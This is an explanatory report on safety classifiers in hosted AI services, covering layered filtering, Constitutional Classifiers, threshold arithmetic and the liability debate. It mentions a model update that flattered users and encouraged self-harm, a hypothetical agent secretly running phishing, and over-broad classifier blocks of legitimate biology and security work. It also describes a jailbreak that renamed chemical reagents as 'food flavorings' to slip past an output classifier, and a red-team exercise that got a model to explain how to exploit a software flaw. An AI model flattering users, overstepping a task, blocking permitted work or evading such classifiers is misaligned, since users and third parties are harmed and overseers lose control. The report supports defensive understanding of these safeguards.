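# Safety classifiers in hosted AI services: their spread under liability law and their effects on user trust and open models

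## How a hosted AI service filters requests

A hosted AI service runs an AI model on a company's computers, and people reach it through an app or a programming interface (API), which lets other programs send it requests. Because every request passes through those computers, the company can inspect it before the model answers and inspect the answer before the user reads it. Companies do much of this inspection with safety classifiers, which are automated systems, separate from the model, that judge whether a request or an answer falls in a restricted category, such as help with building a biological weapon. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), by researchers at Google, such classifiers are now standard for frontier models, the most capable ones. If a classifier flags a request or an answer, the user may face anything from a short delay to the loss of their account.

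### Who runs the model

Control over a request depends mostly on whose computer the model runs on. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, do not release the parameters of their strongest models. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them has the model. Users therefore have to go through the developer or one of its cloud partners, and these companies can add a filter, tighten it or withdraw the model.

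An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses two OpenAI releases to show how such models differ from hosted ones. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, because nobody can recall the copies.

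Cloud companies also run open-weight models for their customers, and they can filter these as they would any other model. Microsoft, for instance, applies Azure's default filters to two of Meta's open-weight Llama models that accept both text and images, though the filters check only the text. The host sets these limits, so a customer who dislikes them can run the same weights elsewhere.

A self-hosted model is an open-weight model that runs on hardware the user owns or rents, without the developer's filters. Ordinary hardware can be enough, since the smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models runs in 16 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that determined attackers could retrain the model to get around its refusals, and that OpenAI could neither add protections afterwards nor revoke access. Businesses that want the protections of OpenAI's hosted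 products may have to build them themselves. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but as Casper and colleagues point out, anyone who runs the model can easily switch it off.

On a self-hosted machine, the only remaining safeguard is the model's own training to refuse, and fine-tuning (further training on new examples) can remove that too. An open-weight model altered in this way is called an uncensored model.

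### One request through the layers

A security consultant hired to test a client's old web server might ask Claude for code that exploits a known flaw in it. The request is dual-use because the code would work equally well for an attacker.

Anthropic's usage policy, which sets out what customers may and may not do with Claude, applies before a user types anything. The policy does not block requests by itself, but Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that the company's tests of the policy shape both Claude's training and the detection systems.

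The input classifier checks the request next. Anthropic's classifiers are Claude models, prompted or specially trained for the task, and the company can run several at once, each to detect one kind of harm. They check more than the consultant's latest message. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, an Anthropic help page for users, lists stored memories, web search results, files and material from connected apps among the things checked, so text that the user never typed can trigger a classifier. A request flagged at this stage is not always blocked. For suspected spam or malware, Anthropic can steer the answer by adding to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads along with the conversation.

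If the request gets through, the model may still decline it. Developers train models to do so with feedback from human or AI raters. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* treats this training as the first line of defence against misuse, but not yet robust enough to prevent all of it, so developers also put classifiers around the model.

An output classifier checks the model's answer and can stop it after part of the text has reached the screen. In that case, Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to treat the text as incomplete and discard it.

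The last layer works on accounts and may take much longer. Anthropic condenses individual interactions into summaries and then analyses the summaries, looking for misuse that shows only in bulk, such as an automated influence campaign. Microsoft describes its own procedure on Azure in more detail:

1. Classifiers score the harmful content in a customer's requests and answers.
2. A second system looks for patterns. Frequent or severe flags raise the score, and so do signs of intent, such as repeated jailbreak attempts (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards).
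3. An AI model reviews a sample of the flagged material. Microsoft employees may step in where the automated review is not confident enough.
4. If the review confirms abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem. Severe or repeated abuse, or a failure to respond, can end in suspension or termination.

Developers stack safeguards this way so that the failure of one does less damage. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this strategy defence-in-depth.

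A user whose request is denied may not know whether the model or a classifier was responsible. The model may refuse because its developer trained it to, or a classifier may block the request or the answer regardless of what the model would have said. Anthropic's API labels both outcomes "refusal", but a second field identifies the classifier responsible for a block. The named categories are cyber harm, biological harm, work on frontier language models, attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, and a general category for the rest of the usage policy. Some blocks have grounds other than public danger. For example, Anthropic explains the frontier-model category by its commercial terms, which restrict the use of Claude to develop competing models.

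Classifiers also make mistakes. Microsoft defines a false positive as harmless content that the system flags as harmful. A false negative is harmful content that the system fails to flag.

### Several companies can filter the same request

Google Cloud, which offers Anthropic's Claude models, screens requests to them with its own classifier. According to Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, the classifier scans only the images that customers send, looking for suspected child sexual abuse material, and does not check Claude's output. It is separate from the filters that Anthropic ships with its models, so a request with an image must pass both companies' checks. When Google's classifier blocks a request, the developer's program receives a short message giving "prohibited content" as the reason. Both companies' blocks arrive with the standard HTTP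 status code for success, so a program that checks only for error codes would miss them.

Microsoft's general-purpose filters on Azure sort content into four categories (violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm) and grade its severity as safe, low, medium or high. By default, Azure blocks text graded medium or high in both requests and answers, according to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*. The default for image-generating models is stricter and also blocks content graded low.

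Any customer can adjust the setting for each category, separately for requests and answers. The "low" setting is the strictest because it catches everything from low severity upwards. Customers can also add lists of forbidden words and, without asking Microsoft, switch some other filters on or off, including those that detect jailbreaks and copyrighted text. They need Microsoft's approval to switch off the four main filters or have them label content without blocking it. Microsoft's published limited-access rules allow only customers who are managed by a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme to request this approval.

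The filters have more to check when the customer builds an agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a browser or a database. Microsoft offers four checkpoints for agents: the user's input, the instruction the agent is about to send to a tool, the tool's response, and the final output. The two tool checkpoints are still in preview. If a customer attaches a set of filters to an agent, that set completely replaces the underlying model's set, so any check included only in the model's set does not run. Microsoft estimates that each checkpoint adds roughly 50 to 100 milliseconds.

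Who reviews the account depends on who operates the model, not on who bills the customer. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models on Azure itself, and its employees review flagged requests; OpenAI has no access to those requests. Customers pay for Claude on Azure through Microsoft's marketplace, but Anthropic operates the service, even when it runs on Microsoft's hardware. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* specifies that content flagged by Anthropic's safety systems goes to Anthropic for review.

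The company that built the app can also filter requests. The maker of a homework helper for children may want stricter rules than any model developer would impose on adults, and can screen messages before sending them to the model. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends the company's free Moderation API, a ready-made classifier, to developers who want to check content in their own products.

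### What can follow a flag

The mildest response to a flagged request is a label that blocks nothing, which Azure offers to approved customers. The most familiar response is a block. A fallback, in which a less capable model answers the request, is an intermediate response.

Anthropic uses fallbacks heavily for its Claude Fable models. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says users of Fable 5 and 5.1 should expect them for offensive cybersecurity and for a large share of dual-use biology questions. The consultant's request for exploit code would probably go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the app, the consultant would see a notice that the model had switched, and the answer would be labelled with the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays with the weaker model until the user switches back, after which it may fall back again if it still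 contains the original request. If users turn off automatic switching, the chat pauses instead, and they can edit the message or send it to another model themselves. Anthropic also runs verified access programmes, with looser restrictions for users who prove their identity and purpose.

Developers who use Claude through the API receive the block unless they set up a fallback. Anthropic charges for requests about biology, frontier-model development and reasoning extraction that its classifiers block before any output, to discourage large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards. It chose those categories because it measures few false positives in them.

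OpenAI's published checks for developers apply to the customer as a whole as well as to each request. OpenAI introduced them with GPT-5, and they currently cover suspicious biological and chemical activity. The company sorts requests by risk and responds in steps. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes similar checks for the company's models most capable of hacking. OpenAI sends error messages and emails to the developer, so what the end user sees depends largely on how the developer has built the app.

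| What OpenAI does | What the developer sees | What the end user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back an answer while it runs further checks | A late start, or a request that stops before producing any text | A wait, then an answer or nothing |
| Warns an organisation after repeated high-risk requests | An error and a warning email | Whatever the app displays when a request fails |
| Cuts the organisation off if the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days | Requests to the model no longer work | The feature stops working for everyone |
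| Blocks one user after a high-confidence violation | An "identifier blocked" error on each later request from that user | The blocked user loses the model; others keep it |
| Suspends access over suspicious cyber activity | An error with the code "cyber_policy" | One user, or every user of the app, loses access for a time |

OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that developers attach a safety identifier to each request. The identifier is a stable code for the individual end user, scrambled so that it does not reveal a name or email address. It lets OpenAI act against only the person whose requests look dangerous. If a developer does not use identifiers, OpenAI may suspend the developer's entire organisation under the cybersecurity rules because of one person's requests. OpenAI cannot currently unblock an individual identifier, and developers must make sure that a blocked user does not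 open a new account.

If a customer has zero data retention, an agreement that the provider keeps no copy of their prompts and answers, OpenAI also stops individual suspicious cyber requests, sometimes in the middle of an answer. A cyber suspension lasts seven days, and a customer who thinks it is mistaken and needs access back sooner can appeal to OpenAI's support staff.

OpenAI also runs a monitor that can stop a conversation if an agent may not be following the user's instructions. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* says it checks consequential actions, such as deleting files or transferring sensitive data. A flag does not mean that the user broke a rule. The monitor runs while the agent acts, not beforehand, so files may already be deleted when the conversation stops. According to OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, ChatGPT users can review a list of findings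 and sometimes let the agent continue. On a phone or under zero data retention, OpenAI may be unable to give a detailed explanation, in which case the user cannot resume the chat.

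## How the classifiers are built and where the threshold is set

A safety classifier gives a piece of text a score, and the service blocks the text if the score reaches a set threshold. Engineers can make the scores more accurate by training a better classifier, but with any given classifier, a lower threshold blocks more harmful requests and more harmless ones. Choosing the threshold therefore requires weighing the harm of missing dangerous requests against the harm of blocking legitimate ones. Anthropic has described how it trained the classifiers and chose the thresholds for its Constitutional Classifiers, which it first built to keep Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

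### From written rules to a trained classifier

Constitutional classifiers are named after a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language that sets out which content to allow and which to restrict. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives the example of rules that allow recipes for mustard but restrict recipes for mustard gas.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind that summary, includes a full set of rules for chemical weapons. The restricted list covers acquiring, producing and delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals, and getting around export controls and supplier checks. The much longer allowed list includes the chemistry of cooking, batteries and fireworks. It also includes phishing scams and hacking into hospitals, which count as harmless here only because they are unrelated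 to chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues consider the allowed list essential for limiting mistaken blocks, because the classifier learns from it where the restricted area ends.

The rules then become training data in several steps:

1. A "helpful-only" model, trained to assist with anything and refuse nothing, writes requests that span the categories on both lists. It also writes harmful and harmless answers to them, and another model filters out any accidental refusals.
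2. Software multiplies the examples by translating them, rephrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. A model that has read descriptions of jailbreak techniques invents new attacks, some of them spread over a long conversation.
4. Anthropic adds ordinary harmless requests, which it collected from contractors and not from its customers' conversations.
5. Engineers fine-tune language models on the labelled examples until they can tell the two kinds apart.

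The first version used two such models. The input classifier read the whole request. The output classifier read the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each token estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful. If the estimate passed the threshold, the answer stopped there.

Because stopping an answer partway cannot be undone, the later part of training used the output classifier's highest estimate so far as its prediction at each token, even if the text had since become harmless. This method usually stopped attacks in time, but in a test with 10,000 attacks, 117 of the answers that the output classifier cut off already contained harmful detail.

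### What the first version cost

In their first prototype, Sharma and colleagues put resistance to attack above everything else. It blocked about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable as a product. They then lengthened the allowed list, reset the thresholds and switched to a smaller, cheaper model.

The improved version cut the success rate of machine-generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, and the system used 23.7% more computation than the model alone.

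The rise in refusals was about 19 conversations, which Anthropic reported was not statistically significant. This result also applies only to the chemical-weapons rules. When Sharma and colleagues used the improved method with the prototype's broader rules, the false-positive rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%. A false-positive rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which subjects the classifier covers.

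### The 2026 system

Attackers could exploit the fact that requests and answers were checked separately. They could tell Claude to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", and the output classifier, which did not receive that instruction, would process an answer that appeared to be about food. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addressed this with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. It resisted attacks better than the earlier pair of classifiers but needed about 50% more compute.

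To bring the cost down, they put a much cheaper check in front. As Claude processes text, every layer of its network produces intermediate numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations from all the layers, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The probe needs very little extra computation because Claude has already produced the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe for a 27-billion-parameter version of Google's open-weight Gemma model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about eight billion operations per token.

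The probe screens every exchange while Claude is writing. If its score passes a first threshold, the system sends the exchange to a stronger classifier, a fine-tuned version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 55% and the stronger classifier's at 45%, and refuses if the result is too high.

The first threshold can be low because crossing it does the user no harm. In a month-long shadow deployment from December 2025, classifiers judged live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on it. The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system would have refused 0.05% of queries, or about one in 110 of the exchanges the probe passed on.

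OpenAI also screens in two stages, but its first stage checks the subject of a text, such as whether it concerns biology at all, while Anthropic's probe checks for signs of harm. The probe is not accurate enough to use alone, since it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. But the probe and the classifiers made different mistakes, so combining their scores worked better than using either score alone.

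A single flag ends the answer, so the probe has about 1,000 chances to wrongly block a 1,000-token answer. Cunningham and colleagues therefore trained it on scores averaged over 16 tokens, so that one odd word would not trigger a block. They also adjusted the training so that the probe could rate the harmless opening of a harmful answer as harmless.

Their comparison of four designs shows what each change achieved. The first row is their own rebuilt version of the 2025 design.

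| Design | Computation (2025 design = 100) | Share of production queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The often-quoted 40-fold reduction in computation compares the final design with the single exchange classifier. The reduction is about 29-fold compared with the rebuilt 2025 design. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the system would add roughly 1% to computation if it guarded Claude Opus 4.

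Anthropic also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but these figures are hard to compare because the first counts conversations and the second counts queries, and the two systems used different rules and thresholds. The final system refused about a third fewer queries than the rebuilt 2025 design, but more than either intermediate design. The main gains from the probe were lower computing costs and, in Anthropic's tests, better resistance to attack.

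### Other guardrail models

Companies that cannot use Anthropic's classifiers can choose from many ready-made ones, often sold or released as "guardrail models". *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, compares a range of them, including Meta's Llama Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, OpenAI's moderation service and several models from NVIDIA, which was a partner in the project. The comparison does not include Anthropic's classifiers.

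Each model classified the same 7,232 prompts from three public collections. One consists of real messages to a chatbot, about 7% of them toxic. Another has 250 safe prompts that contain alarming words, to identify classifiers that react to vocabulary. Artificial Analysis reported recall, the share of unsafe prompts that a model catches, and specificity, the share of safe prompts that it lets through. Some models caught more unsafe prompts than others but also blocked more safe ones. Artificial Analysis concluded that no model is best for every product. A creative writing tool can tolerate missing a few unsafe prompts, while a clinical tool may have to accept blocking more safe ones.

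The models also differ in where their rules come from. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reads a policy that the operator supplies with each request, so the operator can change the rules by editing the policy. A Constitutional Classifier learns its rules in training and needs retraining when they change. But it can be smaller and cheaper to run, and its developer can train it against weaknesses that attackers have found.

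*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) reports results for 14 downloadable models. Recall ranged from 16% to 84%, and larger models did not do better. The top scorer, Alibaba's Qwen Guard, also flagged about 46% of the safe examples. That figure is not comparable to Anthropic's 0.05%, because all the safe examples came from a collection of potentially toxic text. An automated toxicity score decided which ones counted as safe, so many were borderline by design, whereas most requests to a hosted service are far from borderline.

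### Deriving the threshold

Suppose a classifier estimates that a request has probability p of being harmful. Let C be the cost of a wrong block and L the cost of a missed harm, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. If the provider blocks the request, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)C. If it allows the request, the expected cost is pL. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

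pL > (1 − p)C

Adding pC to both sides gives p(C + L) > C, so the provider should block when

p > C / (C + L)

If missing a harmful request is as bad as blocking a harmless one, the provider should block any request that is more than 50% likely to be harmful. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%, and the provider should block some requests that are almost certainly harmless. For mass-casualty weapons, a miss could be millions of times as bad, which would put the threshold close to zero.

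The formula also shows why a provider might prefer a fallback to a block. C is smaller with a fallback because a user loses less by getting an answer from a slightly weaker model than by getting no answer. If a fallback cuts C to a tenth and L stays at 99 times the original C, the threshold drops from 1% to about 0.1%. The provider then has a reason to flag more requests, including more harmless ones. This reasoning holds only if the weaker model cannot do the harm either.

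L should count only the harm that a block would prevent. Anthropic applies this idea to software vulnerabilities in its description of the cybersecurity safeguards on Claude Fable 5. It tries to stop the model from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find, but sees more benefit in letting the model find and fix flaws that many models can find. A provider's own L may include lawsuits and fines as well as harm to the public.

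Developers may set thresholds without estimating how much harm a missed attack or a wrong block does. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most attacks within fixed limits on wrong blocks. One limit allowed false positives to rise by at most half a percentage point on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Choosing such a limit still means weighing wrong blocks against missed attacks, since a stricter limit would have let more attacks through.

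The limit also holds only for the traffic the developer measured it on. Cunningham and colleagues set their early classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, but the same designs refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of Anthropic's own traffic. A classifier's score may not be an accurate probability, and an attacker will try to make it too low.

Lowering the threshold for flagging text can catch more harmful content but also flag more safe content, as results for Qwen Guard show. The model sorts text into safe, unsafe and controversial, so an operator has to decide whether to treat controversial text as unsafe. Harsh and colleagues found that doing so raised recall, the share of harmful content caught, from 47% to 84%. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, fell from 89% to 69%. They judged the change worthwhile because missing harmful content is worse than flagging safe content.

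Whether that is right depends on how common harmful requests are. In the test set, where more than half the examples were unsafe, the change produced about 0.9 extra wrong flags for each extra catch. With the same error rates and one harmful request in a thousand, it would produce about 1,050 for each extra catch. The change would then be worthwhile only if missing a harmful request did over a thousand times as much harm as wrongly blocking a harmless one. That may be true for weapons, but it is hard to believe for profanity, one of the categories in the test.

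### The safety margin

When L is much larger than C, the best threshold is far below 50%, so the provider knowingly blocks many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls these requests the safety margin. With a threshold of 1%, for example, the margin would contain every request with a probability of harm between 1% and 50%. Anthropic has not published the actual numbers.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains the margin in the most detail. The company wrote it at the end of June, when Fable 5 was about to return after a government order had taken it offline. The margin means that a request has to look very clearly safe to pass the classifier, and users see the result as a refusal of a reasonable request. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model so that it could offer the model's other abilities widely.

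The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. An attack that only just gets past the classifier is likely to reach a harmless task inside the margin, and would have to go further to reach a dangerous one. Anthropic says the incident behind the government order was an attack of this kind. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to demonstrate how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that less capable models could do the same. It nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and acknowledged that this classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

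In July, Anthropic listed what the cybersecurity classifiers should do with four kinds of request:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, malware development, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Exploit code, penetration testing, finding flaws that other models cannot | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
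| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, with some wrong blocks |

The safety margin covers much of the third row and some of the fourth. The security consultant who wants exploit code for a client's server is in the second row, so shrinking the margin would not help them. Anthropic says that legitimate and harmful work in this row differ in who is doing it and with what authorisation. A classifier that reads only the conversation cannot check identity or authorisation, however well its developer trains it.

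Some requests that belong in different categories look very similar. For example, reverse-engineering malware is benign and debugging it is prohibited, though both requests might contain the same code. Better training can help the classifier learn to tell these tasks apart.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a classifier so broad that it blocked almost all biology queries, because waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the model by weeks or months. The company then rewrote the classifier's constitution with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, asked experts to comment and retrained the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), biology-related fallbacks, in which requests go to the weaker Claude Opus 5, fell by about 85% in the company's tests. Requests in fields such as virology and toxicology still fell back to that model. Raising the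 threshold would also have reduced fallbacks, but it would have let through more of the dangerous requests.

Anthropic has also argued that a hidden safeguard needs less margin than a visible one. Fable 5 launched with hidden limits on requests about developing frontier language models. Anthropic explained in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) that users can probe a visible safeguard to find its edges, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said a hidden one can be narrower and produce very few false positives. Anthropic nevertheless decided that hiding the limits was the wrong choice and made them visible. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers.

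### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a very accurate classifier flags mostly harmless requests if harmful ones are rare enough. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 10 are harmful, and its classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.05% of the others. It would flag about 500 harmless requests and 9 or 10 harmful ones.

- Correct flags: 95% of 10, or 9.5 on average.
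- Wrong flags: 0.05% of 999,990, or about 500.
- Share of flags that are correct: 9.5 out of 509.5, or about 2%.

The 95% is close to the first version's result against jailbreaks, and the 0.05% is the 2026 system's refusal rate. The number of harmful requests is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If 1,000 of the million requests were harmful, about 66% of the same classifier's flags would be correct. If only 10 were harmful, the false-positive rate would have to fall about fiftyfold, to roughly 0.001%, for half the flags to be correct.

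The service in the example makes about 53 wrong blocks for each harmful request it stops. Filtering is justified if a missed harmful request does more than 53 times as much damage as a wrong block. That condition is easy to meet for help with a nerve agent but hard to meet for a rude joke, so the 2% figure alone does not show that the classifier is broken or that the provider should switch it off.

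The figure matters more for closing accounts than for blocking answers. If the provider closed an account after a single flag, about 98% of the closures would be mistakes. A business may lose its product when its account is wrongly closed, whereas a wrong block withholds only one answer, so C is much larger for closures and the threshold for them should be much higher.

Repeated flags are better evidence of misuse than a single flag. If false positives occurred at random, only about 0.12% of harmless users who each made 100 requests would get two or more. But some harmless users are flagged repeatedly because of their work. A virologist, for example, can trigger the same classifier every day, so even a long record of flags may need human review.

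### From requests to sessions

A false-positive rate of 0.05% applies to each harmless request, so the chance of at least one wrong block grows with the number of requests. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that 100 harmless requests all get through is 0.9995¹⁰⁰, or about 95.1%, which leaves about a 5% chance of at least one wrong block. With 1,000 requests, which an agent can reach by sending one for every step of a long task, that chance is about 39%.

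Confusing a rate per conversation with a rate per request can change the result a great deal. The first version's figure of 0.38 percentage points was per conversation. Reading it as a rate per request would give a 32% chance of a wrong block in a session of 100 requests, which the original measurement does not support.

In practice, requests are not independent, because those in one session tend to share a subject and often the same files. Suppose again that 0.05% of all requests are wrongly blocked and that every session has 100 requests. If no session has more than one wrongly blocked request, 5% of sessions are affected. If every request in an affected session is wrongly blocked, 0.05% of sessions are affected. The same error rate can therefore mean a small nuisance for many users or a useless product for a few. Fable 5 was close to the second case for biologists at launch, when Anthropic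 blocked almost all of their queries so that it could offer the model to everyone else.

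## Three views on who should set the limits

Anthropic by itself made the decision about the biologists. The company's defenders think a provider should make such decisions because it runs the model and is the first to learn what the model can do. Many lawyers, legislators and bereaved parents don't trust providers to choose well unless the law makes them pay for the harm their models cause. Engineers and security researchers more often complain that companies stop them from doing lawful work, and some want users to set their own limits.

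### Providers should filter

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it based its case for filters on uplift, meaning help towards serious harm that an attacker could not have got elsewhere, for instance from a search engine. Fable 5 is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Criminals can make money from that skill, so Anthropic expected them to try hard to get round its safeguards. It also expected many requests to be dual-use, and concluded that the filters had to cover a broad area.

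Its example from biology concerns adeno-associated viruses, which researchers use to deliver gene therapies. Anthropic asked its models to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Nobody had trained them for this, yet they did better than specialised protein models. That skill would be useful both to a company developing a therapy and to someone designing a dangerous virus. The provider can withhold it from strangers only as long as the weights are not released. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* in January, Fortune (2026) pointed out that he had warned for years that AI could help people make biological and chemical weapons.

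A host can also withhold a skill from some people and give it to others. Vetted cyber defenders get Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 with the cybersecurity filters lifted. For everyone else, Anthropic decides what to block by comparing what attackers and defenders would gain. It blocks some techniques, such as evading antivirus software, because they do so much harm in real attacks, though it accepts that defenders regularly use them too. It is more lenient about finding flaws because it shares security researchers' long-held view that reporting a flaw responsibly helps defenders more than attackers.

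Hosting also lets the provider watch for misuse and react to it, whereas nobody keeps such a watch over a self-hosted model. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on a wide range of harmful requests, so it aims to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale. To help it do this, it keeps all traffic to Fable 5 for 30 days, including traffic from business customers.

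The provider of a hosted model can repair a safeguard that fails. On June 12 the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. It restored access on July 1, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reported that the models returned with extra limits to meet the government's concerns. OpenAI could not withdraw gpt-oss or change its safeguards in this way. Repairs can also loosen a filter, as happened with Fable 5's biology classifier.

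Defenders of strict filters also argue that the filters let the public have a strong model earlier. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies, and said it would not release such capabilities generally until it had safeguards that reliably prevent misuse. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that users who complain about fallbacks are wrong to compare Fable 5 with an unfiltered version, which Anthropic was never going to sell them. Without the filters, they would have had the older Opus model for every request, so getting it for only a few is an improvement. He still wants Anthropic to cut false positives drastically.

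This argument depends on Anthropic having been willing to hold the model back, as its conduct between April and June suggests it was. The argument is weaker if a competitor sells an equally capable model with lighter filters, because users could then switch to something better than Opus. It also doesn't address the problem of customers whose working programs break because of a new filter.

### The law should make providers answer for harm

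A provider that sets its own limits will weigh the harm to itself, but much of the harm from a dangerous request that its classifier misses falls on other people. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), law professor Gabriel Weil argues that developers and users keep the revenue and savings from AI while third parties bear much of the harm. A dissatisfied customer can switch to a competitor, but a stranger whose identity an AI agent has stolen has no such leverage. Weil compares the problem to pollution, where it makes sense to charge a steelworks for the damage it causes even though its product is useful.

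Weil favours strict liability for AI, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under the ordinary law of negligence, the victim has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, and Weil expects courts to interpret that too narrowly. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been enough. With AI, he expects courts to check for well-established safety practices without asking whether the company should have built such a system at all. The law already applies strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger.

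Suppose a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent secretly sends phishing emails and steals people's identities. The victims may not be able to name a precaution that the developer neglected. Weil wants the developer to pay if the user and any company that adapted the model are innocent. He helped design a Rhode Island bill to that effect.

Lawyers also ask who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost, and call that party the cheapest cost avoider. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a growing number of scholars agree, with caveats, that in AI this party is the developer. In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Sharkey (2024) applies the idea even where someone else has altered the product. Her precedent is a case in which a manufacturer made bare-metal turbines and another company added asbestos parts.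 The US Supreme Court held that the turbine maker could be liable to the workers, partly because it was often in a better position to warn them. Sharkey suggests that, by the same reasoning, a developer may have to add safeguards to its image generator after learning that people are retraining the model on child sexual abuse material. This duty could extend to developers of open-weight models, who have no hosted filter to tighten.

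This reasoning applies less well to deliberate misuse. A contributor to *Principles for product liability with application to AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argues that a malicious user can easily prevent the harm by refraining. The maker has to design defences in advance against an intelligent opponent who can respond to each one. This is a good reason to sue the fraudster first when the victim can find him and he has money, but it does little for the victim of an anonymous gang.

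Most of the families who have sued AI companies lost children who used the products. Matthew Raine's son Adam was 16 when he died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In *Questions for the Record* (2025), his written answers to senators, Raine said he believed that OpenAI's systems had flagged Adam's chats for self-harm and that the company had done nothing. He rejects the idea that parents should have kept watch, because he and his wife thought ChatGPT was a homework helper. His earlier testimony, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), accused OpenAI of putting speed and market share ahead of young people's safety.

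Two mothers who sued the companion chatbot company Character.AI testified at the same hearing (Cristiano Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2025). Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide, told the senators that the company had the technology and research to build in safeguards and chose not to. The company has kept her from reading her son's last messages, which it claims are trade secrets. The other mother, testifying as Jane Doe, said the company had pushed her case into private arbitration under a contract that capped its liability at $100. Both accounts support the complaint that families bear the harm while the company controls the evidence.

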